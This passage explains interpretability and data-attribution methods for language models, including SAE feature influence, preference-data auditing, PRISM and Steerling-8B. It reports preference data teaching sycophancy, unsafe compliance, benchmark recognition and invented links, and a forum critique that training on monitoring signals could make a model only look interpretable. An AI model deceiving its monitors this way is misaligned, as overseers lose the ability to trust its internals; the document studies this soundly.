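Most of the text in the right leaflet may have nothing to do with the concept, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that this can prevent a method from finding the leaflet. A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the many irrelevant tokens dilute the few that matter. Keeping only the most influential tokens substantially improved several methods' ability to find the right documents, especially when the corpus contained distracting ones.

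A document's loss is a sum over tokens, so its influence score splits exactly into one score per token. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) object in *Correcting Influence* to reading these scores as the effects of single words. Words in a sentence depend on each other, so the score for "tablets" also reflects the words around it. The split also covers only tokens the model was trained to predict. If training on a multiple-choice question uses only the loss on the answer, the words of the question get no score.

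The method traces influence through the features of an SAE inserted at a middle layer, and treats the layers below it as fixed. Each training example is then represented by a list r of feature activations, from which the upper layers compute the answer. Let G(r) be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the upper layers' weights. The influence function uses this gradient, so the method must determine how much each feature contributes to it.

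An exact division would apply integrated gradients, with all features at zero as the baseline. To save computation, Yu and colleagues use only the derivative at the features' actual values:

contribution of feature j = r_j · ∂G/∂r_j

Calculating this for thousands of features would take a separate pass for each, but there is a shortcut. The program first computes s = H⁻¹∇f, where f stands for the test output and H covers only the upper layers. The product s · G(r) is a single number, so one further backward pass gives its derivative for every feature:

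influence of feature j = −r_j · ∂(s · G)/∂r_j

A feature with an activation of 2 and a derivative of −0.3 scores 0.6, while an inactive feature always scores zero. In practice the shortcut was 10 to 20 times faster. Finally, the program colors the words in the training example that activated the highest-scoring features.

The saving brings back a familiar weakness of gradients, since two interchangeable features can both score zero.

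Yu and colleagues tested the method on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, both fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Inserting the SAE lowered the Llama model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, by 2.4 percentage points and the Qwen model's by 0.8. About 99% of pairs of SAE features were nearly uncorrelated, compared with 65% for the text embeddings and 2% for the hidden states before the SAE. To limit computation, the program scored only the 1% to 10% of training examples whose gradients were most similar to the test question's.

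In one case, the test question was about why the Earth's rotation makes Orion appear to change position. The most influential training example was a question about when the rotating Earth causes stars to appear to move across the sky. One feature activated on "Earth rotating on its axis" and "across the sky", and another on words such as "causes", "appear" and "daytime". The result is sensible, but the two questions share so many words that a keyword search might have found the same example.

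In a quantitative test, the researchers averaged each feature's influence over the training examples and switched off the most influential features while the model answered a test question. Removing 50 to 100 of them often changed the answer, and disrupted answers more than removing the most active features, the most frequently active ones or random ones. Keeping only the most influential features also preserved more answers than keeping only features selected in those other ways.

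These results are good evidence that the features matter for the answer, but not that the highlighted training examples taught the model those features, because nobody retrained the model without them. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare their method with standard data attribution. They caution that the colored words come from the feature scores and can blur together when several related words activate one feature. For the British leaflet, highlighting "8 tablets" would help a developer see why the leaflet scored high, but it wouldn't confirm that those words caused the error.

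### Checking data before training

A developer can also examine what a model is likely to learn from a dataset before training on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this for preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. Each example in preference data contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The examples don't include the reason one response is better, so the model may learn from differences nobody intended it to learn, such as longer answers or more emojis.

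The researchers run an SAE over the prompts and both responses, and merge features that tend to occur together into clusters. They then measure how much more active each cluster is in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and look for clusters where this difference is larger in one part of the data than in the rest. They compare against the rest of the data because preferred responses may activate more features simply by being longer. One version of the search groups the data by response topic, and the other by prompt content.

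This resembles Projection Difference but uses the rejected response instead of the model's own answer. It needs no gradients, and it describes the dataset without scoring any example's influence on the trained model.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and measured how the features in its responses changed. Grouping by response topic predicted the changes with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.58 for grouping by prompt. Many prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data, which is probably too little to have a clear effect on the model. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the results don't show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts.

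The search found examples in Dolci that teach several unwanted behaviors. Some preferred responses complied with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did worse on tests of whether it refuses them. Other examples taught the model to agree too readily with speculative physics, to write objectionable fan fiction, to recognize which benchmark a question came from, and to add links, most of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

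Removing the responsible examples is one remedy. Another is reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept from the reward that training maximizes:

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Subtracting a negative multiple encourages a concept instead. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

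The narrower problems were harder to fix. Of the four that the researchers found by grouping prompts, only the invented links showed a statistically significant decrease. When they filtered out the fan fiction examples, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found many more similar stories in the data from an earlier fine-tuning stage, and suggest that DPO amplified what the model had already learned there. A developer who removes British leaflets from one training stage could have the same problem if an earlier stage had already taught the model the British limit.

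Concepts also overlap, which makes targeted repairs difficult. Penalizing bold text also reduced tables and emojis. Penalties based on SAE features had fewer side effects than those based on probes but reduced formatting less overall, probably because the SAE had split "bold text" into several narrower features.

### PRISM, a model built from prototypes

All the methods so far look for a link between training data and concepts in a model not designed to have one. Ley and colleagues instead train a model, PRISM, around prototypes, which are vectors that stay close to the hidden states of actual training text. PRISM is an ordinary transformer except for the last step before the logits.

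PRISM compares the final hidden state h with each prototype p_i. If the cosine similarity is positive and among the k highest, it becomes the activation a_i, and all other activations are zero. The active prototypes add up to an approximation of the hidden state, and a residual r contains the rest. The logit of token y is therefore

ℓ_y = Σ_i a_i (p_i · W_y) + r · W_y

This has the same form as the sum for an SAE. The difference lies in the training, which minimizes four terms at once:

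loss = prediction loss + λ_r ‖r‖² − (λ₁/K) Σ_i max_t a_ti − (λ₂/T) Σ_t max_i a_ti

The prediction loss is the usual next-token loss. The second term keeps the residual small, so that the prototypes account for most of the prediction. The third pulls each of the K prototypes toward the most similar of the T token positions in the current batch, and the fourth pulls each position toward its closest prototype. The λs set each term's weight.

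Without the last two terms, the model would learn something like an SAE dictionary. Ley and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Adding the terms raised the prototypes' average similarity to real text from 0.18 to 0.99 and increased the prediction loss only slightly, from 1.244 to 1.251. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the most important prototype favored words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the terms, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them.

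Adding prototypes to an already trained model worked less well. The best attempt reached a similarity of 0.47, even though the model predicted text equally well. This supports built-in explanations, because the structure appeared fully only when the whole network was trained with it.

#### One prediction

In one example, the model continues the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". Likely next words include "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Sixteen prototypes are active, and four of them illustrate how the logits arise:

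| Prototype | Words it supports | Apparent theme |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | bit | The phrase "a little bit" |
| P76 | help, work, fix | Practical action |
| P497 | help, love, patience | Social support |
| P884 | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity | Repair in a wider sense |

"Help" gets most of its support from P76 and P497, and "bit" from P605. For each prototype, the program can also show the training passages that activate it most. The passages for P884 involve care, love, effort and creativity. The remaining 12 prototypes and the residual also contribute. In tests on TinyStories, removing the residual raised the prediction loss by 0.64, far less than the 8.08 increase from removing the prototypes.

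Many prototypes in a larger PRISM model capture patterns in the text more than ideas. One predicts years after phrases such as "entered World War II in", and another predicts what follows "http://". An explanation of the answer "8" might therefore point to a prototype for numbers in instructions and to passages from recipes and manuals. This would correctly describe the last step, but it wouldn't help the developer find the source of the British dose.

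#### The cost in accuracy

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives the average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The smallest model has 124 million parameters without the prototypes and about 130 million with them.

| Parameters without prototypes | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
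| 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% |

The tie at 1.6 billion parameters is encouraging, but that PRISM model came from a later run with better settings. With a different training corpus, PRISM scored 47.32% at this size and the ordinary model scored 49.67%. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens, five times as many, to catch up. Random guessing would score about 36% on these benchmarks, so a 2-point gap is a larger share of what the models have learned than it seems. PRISM requires little extra computation. Its largest model has 1.7% more parameters than the ordinary one and trains at 97% of its speed.

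The prototypes can also be used to change what the model writes. Suppressing 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, chosen for their association with sexual words, reduced the average score for sexual content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the quality of the text stayed about the same.

#### Where the speed comes from

Retrieving passages that activate a prototype is a similarity search. To estimate influence, Ley and colleagues use an influence function that treats only the prototypes as adjustable and the rest of the network as fixed. The main part of a training position's gradient for prototype i is then

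gradient for p_i = a_i (Σ_y π(y) W_y − W_next)

where π(y) is the probability that the prototypes alone give token y, and W_next is the output vector of the token that actually came next. A training step on this position pulls the prototype toward that token and away from the others the model expected. If a prototype is inactive, a_i is zero and so is its gradient.

A program can therefore store a short record for each position, containing mainly its active prototypes, their activations, the next token and a compact summary of π. To explain an output, it computes one set of query vectors and compares them with these records, without running the model on the training data again. In the largest model, the gradient for all prototypes would have 26 million numbers per position, but only 32 prototypes are active. At two bytes per number, their identities and activations for 10 billion tokens would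 take about 1.3 terabytes.

The clustering terms also simplify the Hessian. Within this restricted calculation, two prototypes interact only if they are active together, and clustering makes the curvature around each prototype stronger relative to these interactions. The program can then ignore the interactions and keep one number per prototype. This shortcut found about 80% of the training sequences that the full calculation ranked in the top 5%.

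On a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters, scoring from stored records was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues base their reported speedup of roughly 500 times on this result. Without the records, PRISM was only twice as fast as EK-FAC, so almost all of the gain comes from storing results in advance. This is possible because so few prototypes are active at a time.

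The two methods also measure different things. EK-FAC estimates how an example affected weights throughout the network, while PRISM scores only its effect on the prototypes. If training on a leaflet caused an earlier layer to represent "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" as the same drug, and this later activated the wrong prototype, PRISM could give the leaflet a low score. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but EK-FAC itself predicts the effects of retraining imperfectly. Ley and colleagues leave a retraining test to future work and suggest adding prototypes to earlier layers.

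#### From tokens to documents

PRISM's scores apply to single tokens, in both the output and the training data. For the speed tests, Ley and colleagues summed token scores to rank short stories. They consider it an open question whether such sums can coherently explain longer passages and whole documents.

Medicine leaflets show why they might not. A phrase like "Do not take more than" appears in thousands of them, and every copy would receive a similar score for an output that contains it. A long leaflet full of such phrases could outrank a short page that was the model's only source for an unusual dose limit. Ley and colleagues propose training future versions to keep unrelated sources apart, and accounting for boilerplate separately so that it doesn't count as the influence of any one source.

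## Steerling-8B, a model built to give all three attributions

PRISM ties its predictions to training text, but its prototypes have no names. Steerling-8B's developers instead labeled the training text with concepts before they trained the model, and they built a layer that expresses every prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February post releasing the model, describes it as the first that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, concepts and training data. The full paper, by Madsen and colleagues, followed in August.

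The layer adapts the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. Such a classifier first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing color and beak shape, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Text contains far more concepts than anyone can list in advance, so later generative versions added a second set, which the model learns without names.

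Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. In training, it learns to fill in random tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and repeatedly fills the position where it is most confident until the block is full. Each position in a block can depend on later ones, so the model might write "in 24 hours" first and the number of caplets afterward.

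### Five conditions

Agreement and validity, the two tests of faithfulness described at the start, belong to a longer list. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes an attribution meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables that receive scores take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance.
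3. Validity: training prepared the model for that kind of change.
4. Interpretation: the description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the scored variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

The first three conditions concern causes, and the last two concern meaning. An attribution can meet the first three and fail the fourth, as with the variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender, a problem called concept leakage. The developer chooses the tolerance and the fraction, so two models could both meet the definition with very different residuals.

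### Atlas, a vocabulary made before the model

To get descriptions that don't depend on the model, Madsen and colleagues built a labeling pipeline called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model then tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases describing its topic, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags.

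Next, a program converted the tags into vectors and sorted them into 80,000 clusters, so that tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" were grouped together. The Mistral model rated the clusters for coherence, rejected about 17,000, and wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others. Merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts. Adding about 80 tones and a few dozen other labels brought the vocabulary to 33,732 entries, about 8% of which concern medicine.

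Finally, the researchers trained a small model to assign these concepts to any text and ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels fit the text only loosely, averaging 2.94 on new chunks when rated by a language model on a scale where 1 means the concept is absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central. Concepts taken directly from the original tags averaged 3.50. Human raters scored smaller samples about 0.4 higher than the language model did, so the true quality may be somewhat better.

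In the painkiller example, the size of the chunks matters more than these errors. Atlas assigns topics to whole chunks, and an American label with a limit of 6 caplets has the same topic as a British leaflet with a limit of 8.

### Splitting the hidden state

The concept module sits between the last layer and the output weights. It splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i,  û = Σ_j u_j U_j

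Here k_i is the activation of named concept i, a number from 0 to 1 that a small network computes from h, and K_i is that concept's learned direction. The sum û does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the final model at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token. Multiplying by the output weights splits the logit in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

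Suppose the hidden state is (1.6, 3.1) and the output weights are (1, 2) for "8" and (2, 1) for "6". A named concept, "medication dosage", has activation 0.8 and direction (1, 3). An unnamed concept has activation 0.5 and direction (2, 1). Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives (1.8, 2.9), which leaves a residual of (−0.2, 0.2).

| Part | Contribution to "8" | Contribution to "6" | Difference |
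|---|---|---|---|
| Medication dosage | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | +1.6 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Residual | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Total | 7.8 | 6.3 | +1.5 |

The logit for "8" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "6", which makes "8" about 4.5 times as probable. Setting the dosage concept to zero would put "6" ahead by 0.1.

As with a sparse autoencoder, the concept parts and the residual ε add up to the hidden state whatever the concepts are. The module therefore passes the hidden state on unchanged, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. Even if the activations were random numbers, ε would make up the difference and the model would write the same text. An edit has an effect only if the program changes an activation and keeps ε at its old value.

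An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only k̂ + û to the output weights, so every prediction went through concepts, named or unnamed. Madsen and colleagues restored the residual because a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it did clearly worse. For example, it scored about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* still describes the module as forcing every prediction through concepts that people can interpret, which doesn't fit the final model.

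### How training gives each part its role

Since the sum is always correct, only training can make the concepts matter. It minimizes four losses with equal weights:

loss = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the ordinary loss for filling in masked tokens. L_concept compares the named activations with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the program first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

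p = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

With activations of 0.5 and 0.8 at two tokens, p is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The loss is low if p is high for labeled concepts and low for all others. Ismail and colleagues describe a missing label as unknown rather than negative, but this loss treats it as negative. If Atlas fails to label a dosage concept in a leaflet, training pushes the concept's activation down on text that should activate it.

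L_rec trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the directions of the labeled concepts. L_indep penalizes linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, to stop them from encoding the same information. Training also randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model learns to predict without relying on it.

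Early in training the predicted activations were poor, so the program replaced them with Atlas's labels, a technique called teacher forcing. It did this at every step at first and half the time by the end of pretraining. The rate fell to zero during mid-training, which used a further 150 billion tokens.

### Scores for the prompt

For prompt attribution, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. The model has filled in masked text throughout its training, so a masked word is an ordinary input to it. To keep this true for the chat version, Madsen and colleagues masked users' messages as well as answers during fine-tuning, whereas LLaDA, a similar diffusion model, was fine-tuned with only the answers masked.

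Using the mask as the baseline is an improvement over using a zero vector or deleting the word. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from the mask to the actual token as consisting of states the model was trained on, but this is true only of the two ends. In training, each position contains either a token or a mask, never a vector between them, and integrated gradients takes most of its measurements at these intermediate points.

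A simpler method meets the conditions. The paper defines a token's score as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that token. A program can measure this drop directly with one run per token, and the measurement is valid in this model. Integrated gradients usually changes all tokens at once. Its scores then add up to the effect of masking the whole prompt, but they may not match the effect of masking one line of the label. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics tests how closely they match.

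### Scores for concepts

A concept's score for a chunk of output is the sum of its contributions to the chunk's tokens:

Γ_i = Σ_t k_i,t (K_i · W_y_t)

where y_t is the token at position t. If the dosage concept contributes 5.6 to "8" and 3.0 to "caplets", it scores 8.6 for the two together. In a long chunk, a topic that adds a little to every word can outrank the concept that decided the number, so a developer studying the wrong dose should look at the single token and compare it with "6".

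If a program sets a concept's activation to zero and holds everything else fixed, the logit changes by exactly that concept's score. This guarantee is stronger than what an ordinary probe offers, but it covers only one logit and one kind of edit. It doesn't extend to the words that follow, which may change once the first one does.

It also doesn't explain why a concept was active. That depends on the 32 layers before the module, which are as opaque as in any other model. Ismail and colleagues trace the output one step further back by applying integrated gradients to a concept's activation instead of a logit. This could show that the liver warning activated "medication dosage", which then made "8" more likely, but not whether the model had divided 4,000 by 500 or recalled the number from a leaflet.

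### How much the named concepts carry

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues use the share of the logit that comes from the concept module:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The average is 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% in the chat version. Guide Labs reported over 84% in February, and found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This small effect is the best evidence that the model's predictions depend on the concepts, since it can evidently predict well from k̂ + û alone.

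However, these percentages count named and unnamed concepts together, so the share from named concepts could be almost anything. In the painkiller example, the module accounts for 97% of the logit for "8" (7.6 of 7.8), but the named concept alone accounts for 72%.

Two things suggest that the unnamed share is large. First, when Madsen and colleagues compressed the directions of the unnamed concepts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and changed nothing else, the module's total share fell from about 90% to 80%. Second, Atlas's labels are the same for every token in a chunk, so whenever these labels replaced the predicted activations during training, the named part was identical at every position. The named part could make medical words more likely throughout the chunk, but only the unnamed concepts or the residual could determine which word appeared where.

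The measure can also understate the residual's role in a choice between tokens. In the example, the residual contributes less than 3% of the logit for "8", but it accounts for 0.4 of the 1.5-logit lead that "8" has over "6".

The unnamed concepts also have meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them after training by listing the tokens that each direction makes most probable. One concept covers British spelling, another covers "you" in six languages, and a third separates spelled-out numbers from digits. The British spelling concept would be a useful clue if it were active when the model wrote a British dose. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, the unnamed concepts center around 0.20 to 0.30 and the named ones around 0.35 to 0.45, but the two distributions overlap substantially. A language model rated both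 groups about equally crisp. However, the names assigned after training describe the words a concept makes more probable, not when it becomes active, and training did not tie the concept to its name.

### Leakage and the critics

Even a named concept can affect the output in ways its name doesn't describe. In the example, "medication dosage" favors "8" over "6" by 1.6, although both numbers are dosages.

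Leakage arises because the prediction loss also trains the named activations. An activation can take any value from 0 to 1, so the model can use small differences in it to pass on information unrelated to the label. Teacher forcing prevents this while it is used, since the labels contain no such information. Leakage is most likely during mid-training and chat fine-tuning, which ran partly or wholly without teacher forcing. Madsen and colleagues trained the model this way because no labels exist when it is in use, so it has to learn to rely on its own predictions.

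L_indep doesn't remove extra information from the named concepts, because its gradient adjusts only the unnamed ones. It also measures only linear correlation. Its value rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the researchers fine-tuned the model for chat, so the named and unnamed concepts overlap more in that version.

A demonstration in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) may show leakage. The chat version described a computer scientist as a man, but the description became gender-neutral when Plant and Guo suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns". Perhaps the concept simply promotes gendered nouns, but a user looking for the source of a gender bias would be unlikely to guess that from its name.

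A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a broader objection. It describes the module as basically a sparse autoencoder in front of the output weights, with a loss that pulls its activations toward labels. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. Such training might make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

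The paper's partial reply is that these concepts, unlike a sparse autoencoder's, were present while the model's representations formed. Madsen and colleagues also argue that equally good models can have very different internals, so an explanation of one may not hold for another. Fixing the vocabulary before training has the advantage of giving every run the same concepts, but only for the named quarter of the vocabulary. The unnamed concepts could differ from run to run, as an autoencoder's features do.

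On causal effect, I would separate the last step from the rest of the network.

The effect is certain at the last step, because changing an activation changes the logit by a known amount. The objection still applies to earlier steps, because the label loss rewards a dosage concept for being active in text about doses, whether or not the layers that produced "8" used such a concept.

### Similar training text

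For training data, Madsen and colleagues retrieve training text instead of estimating its influence on the output, which they consider intractable at this scale. The program runs a chunk of output through Steerling-8B and averages the hidden states into one vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network, the transducer, converts this into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The program then searches the vectors of about 11 billion training chunks for those closest to the result. Compression reduces each stored vector to 64 bytes, so the index takes up 808 GB.

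The five conditions hardly apply to such a search, because it predicts no testable effect. Madsen and colleagues, who claim only similarity, propose a separate criterion for it, that the scores should reflect the model's actual representation rather than an external metric. They write that this holds by construction if the encoder used for retrieval is the one that feeds into the prediction.

The implementation doesn't meet that criterion. The stored vectors come from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate model that had already processed the corpus for Atlas. The transducer learns to predict the vector that this embedding model would give the same chunk. As its predictions become more accurate, they reflect less of how Steerling-8B represents the text. A perfect transducer would return the same passages as running the embedding model directly on the output text, whichever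 model had written it.

The only accuracy figure for the search is that, given the vector of a stored chunk, it returned that chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compression does little harm to the index, but it doesn't measure how well the transducer works or whether the results are relevant.

In an example from Guide Labs, a sentence proposes to prove by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational. One of the passages retrieved for it is about disproof by counterexample. The passage is related, but it uses a different method and is unlikely to be the source of the proof.

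### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. They fitted the loss as proportional to C^α, where C is the amount of computation, so a more negative α means the loss falls faster as computation increases. Adding the module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models.

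The curve for models with the module looks steeper because the module holds the small models back. Its vocabulary is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The researchers therefore don't believe that the module makes models improve faster with scale. They conclude that interpretability lowers performance by a small, fixed amount, whatever the model's size.

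They describe this result as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets of the small models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The range is wider if it includes Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²². However, that model has no version without the module, so its loss of 2.72 can only be compared with the 2.61 forecast from the small models. There is no sign that the module raises loss more as compute grows, but the models compared directly are all much smaller than 8 billion parameters.

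The next table compares Steerling-8B with models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
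| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them. It beats the two weakest and trails LLaDA, the only other diffusion model, by 10 points. Some of that gap is probably unrelated to concepts, since LLaDA used more compute and its largest leads are in mathematics, which was scarce in Steerling-8B's pretraining text. Heavy masking late in pretraining also lowered Steerling-8B's MMLU score by about a quarter from its peak, to 29.8%, but mid-training more than made up for this drop. The table shows that an interpretable model can match peers from 2023 with less compute, but not how much the concept module lowers scores at this size.

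### Does interpretability improve with scale?

In the small models, all four of the paper's interpretability metrics improved with compute. Steerling-8B's own values were mostly close to the forecasts.

| Metric | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share from the concept module | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
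| Match between names and top tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss is tiny partly because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. Atlas assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts. This means roughly that, if one chunk contains a concept and another doesn't, the model scores the chunk with the concept higher 96.2% of the time.

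For the last row, a language model judged whether the tokens that a concept promotes fit its name. A 3 means a partial fit, and a 4 means a good fit with some noise. The score peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell. These metrics support the claim that the module works better in larger models, but they don't measure leakage or the share of the named concepts, so they can't show that larger models are easier to understand.

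### Steering by concept

To steer the model toward a concept, a program adds the concept's direction to the hidden states of masked positions, from a chosen layer onward:

h ← h + γ K_c / ‖K_c‖

The strength γ is set separately for each concept so that the largest effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. Suppression uses a negative γ and also lowers the logits of the words the concept promotes. Subtracting the concept's direction from the logits would raise the logits of words the concept makes less likely. For a concept about publishing, this subtraction made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely.

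Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, pretrained | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt, pretrained | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, pretrained | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, mid-trained | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

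Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it reduced quality considerably. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they were steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, because the model had not been exposed to injected directions in training. During mid-training, they therefore injected directions and trained the model to activate the matching concept and favor words typical of it. Even then, steering only matched the earlier result for prompting.

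This training also makes steering weaker evidence that a concept shapes the model's ordinary answers, because the model has learned to write about a concept when someone injects its direction. The results from before mid-training are better evidence of a causal role, although the injected direction also reaches the output weights directly, which makes the concept's words more likely.

Guide Labs used concept control to reduce the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 80% to 29%, which was better than fine-tuning a LLaMA 8B model on 10,000 corrective examples. One of the two techniques copies the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto the new prompt. This would presumably make the model refuse harmless questions too, which wouldn't be visible in a test on harmful prompts alone.

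### Later releases

In June 2026 Plant and Guo introduced Clarity, an invitation-only chat platform that runs the chat version of Steerling-8B. Users can click on part of an answer to see its concepts and similar training text, and amplify or suppress concepts. Clarity launched with two of the three attributions, with prompt attribution still to come. Guide Labs' listed posts up to August 13, 2026 include one on scaling laws and one on editing data from single cells, but judging by the titles, none announces a larger language model.

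## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An attribution predicts what would happen if something changed, so the natural way to test it is to make the change. This means editing the prompt, editing the hidden state that represents a concept, or retraining the model on altered data. Nobody has a list of correct scores to check an explanation against, so each test also depends on assumptions about how the change affects the model.

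### Removing text in order of importance

A perturbation curve tests a ranking of the prompt's parts. The program removes the highest-scoring part, then the top two, then the top three, and records how much the output has changed each time. If the ranking is good, the curve rises steeply at first and then levels off.

Suppose four lines of the painkiller label each make up 5% of the prompt. Removing the liver warning lowers the log probability of "8" by 1.2, the line on the active ingredient by 0.4, the alcohol warning by 0.1 and the storage advice by nothing. If these effects simply add up, a method that ranks the lines correctly and one that ranks them in reverse give these curves:

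| Share of the prompt removed | Correct order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Both curves end at 1.7 because the same four lines have been removed by then. With the points joined by straight segments, the area under the curve is 26.75 for the correct order and 7.25 for the reverse. The area depends only on the order, so two methods that rank the lines the same way get the same area, even if one scores the liver warning a hundred times as high as the next line and the other only three times as high.

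Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a chosen highlight instead of a whole ranking. With p for the probability of the original answer, they are often written as

comprehensiveness = p(whole prompt) − p(prompt without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(whole prompt) − p(highlight alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and near-zero sufficiency when both are measured as drops in probability. If "8" has a probability of 0.90 with the full label, 0.30 without the liver warning, and 0.85 with only the warning and the question, the warning's comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and its sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85).

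Together, the two measures distinguish cases that Shapley values score identically. If the label contains the warning twice and the highlight covers one copy, both measures are near zero, because either copy is enough. If the model needs two numbers for a division and the highlight covers only one, both measures are high.

Sun cautions that such tests can remove useful context or give the model unusual input, and that each test covers only one way an answer can depend on a highlight. The baseline problem probably affects sufficiency tests more, since they delete nearly all of the input.

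### How MExGen performed

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* used perturbation curves to compare MExGen with PartitionSHAP. The models summarized news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail and answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. The researchers used 1,000 examples per dataset, or 500 when the larger models wrote summaries, and measured the area under each curve until 20% of the tokens had been removed.

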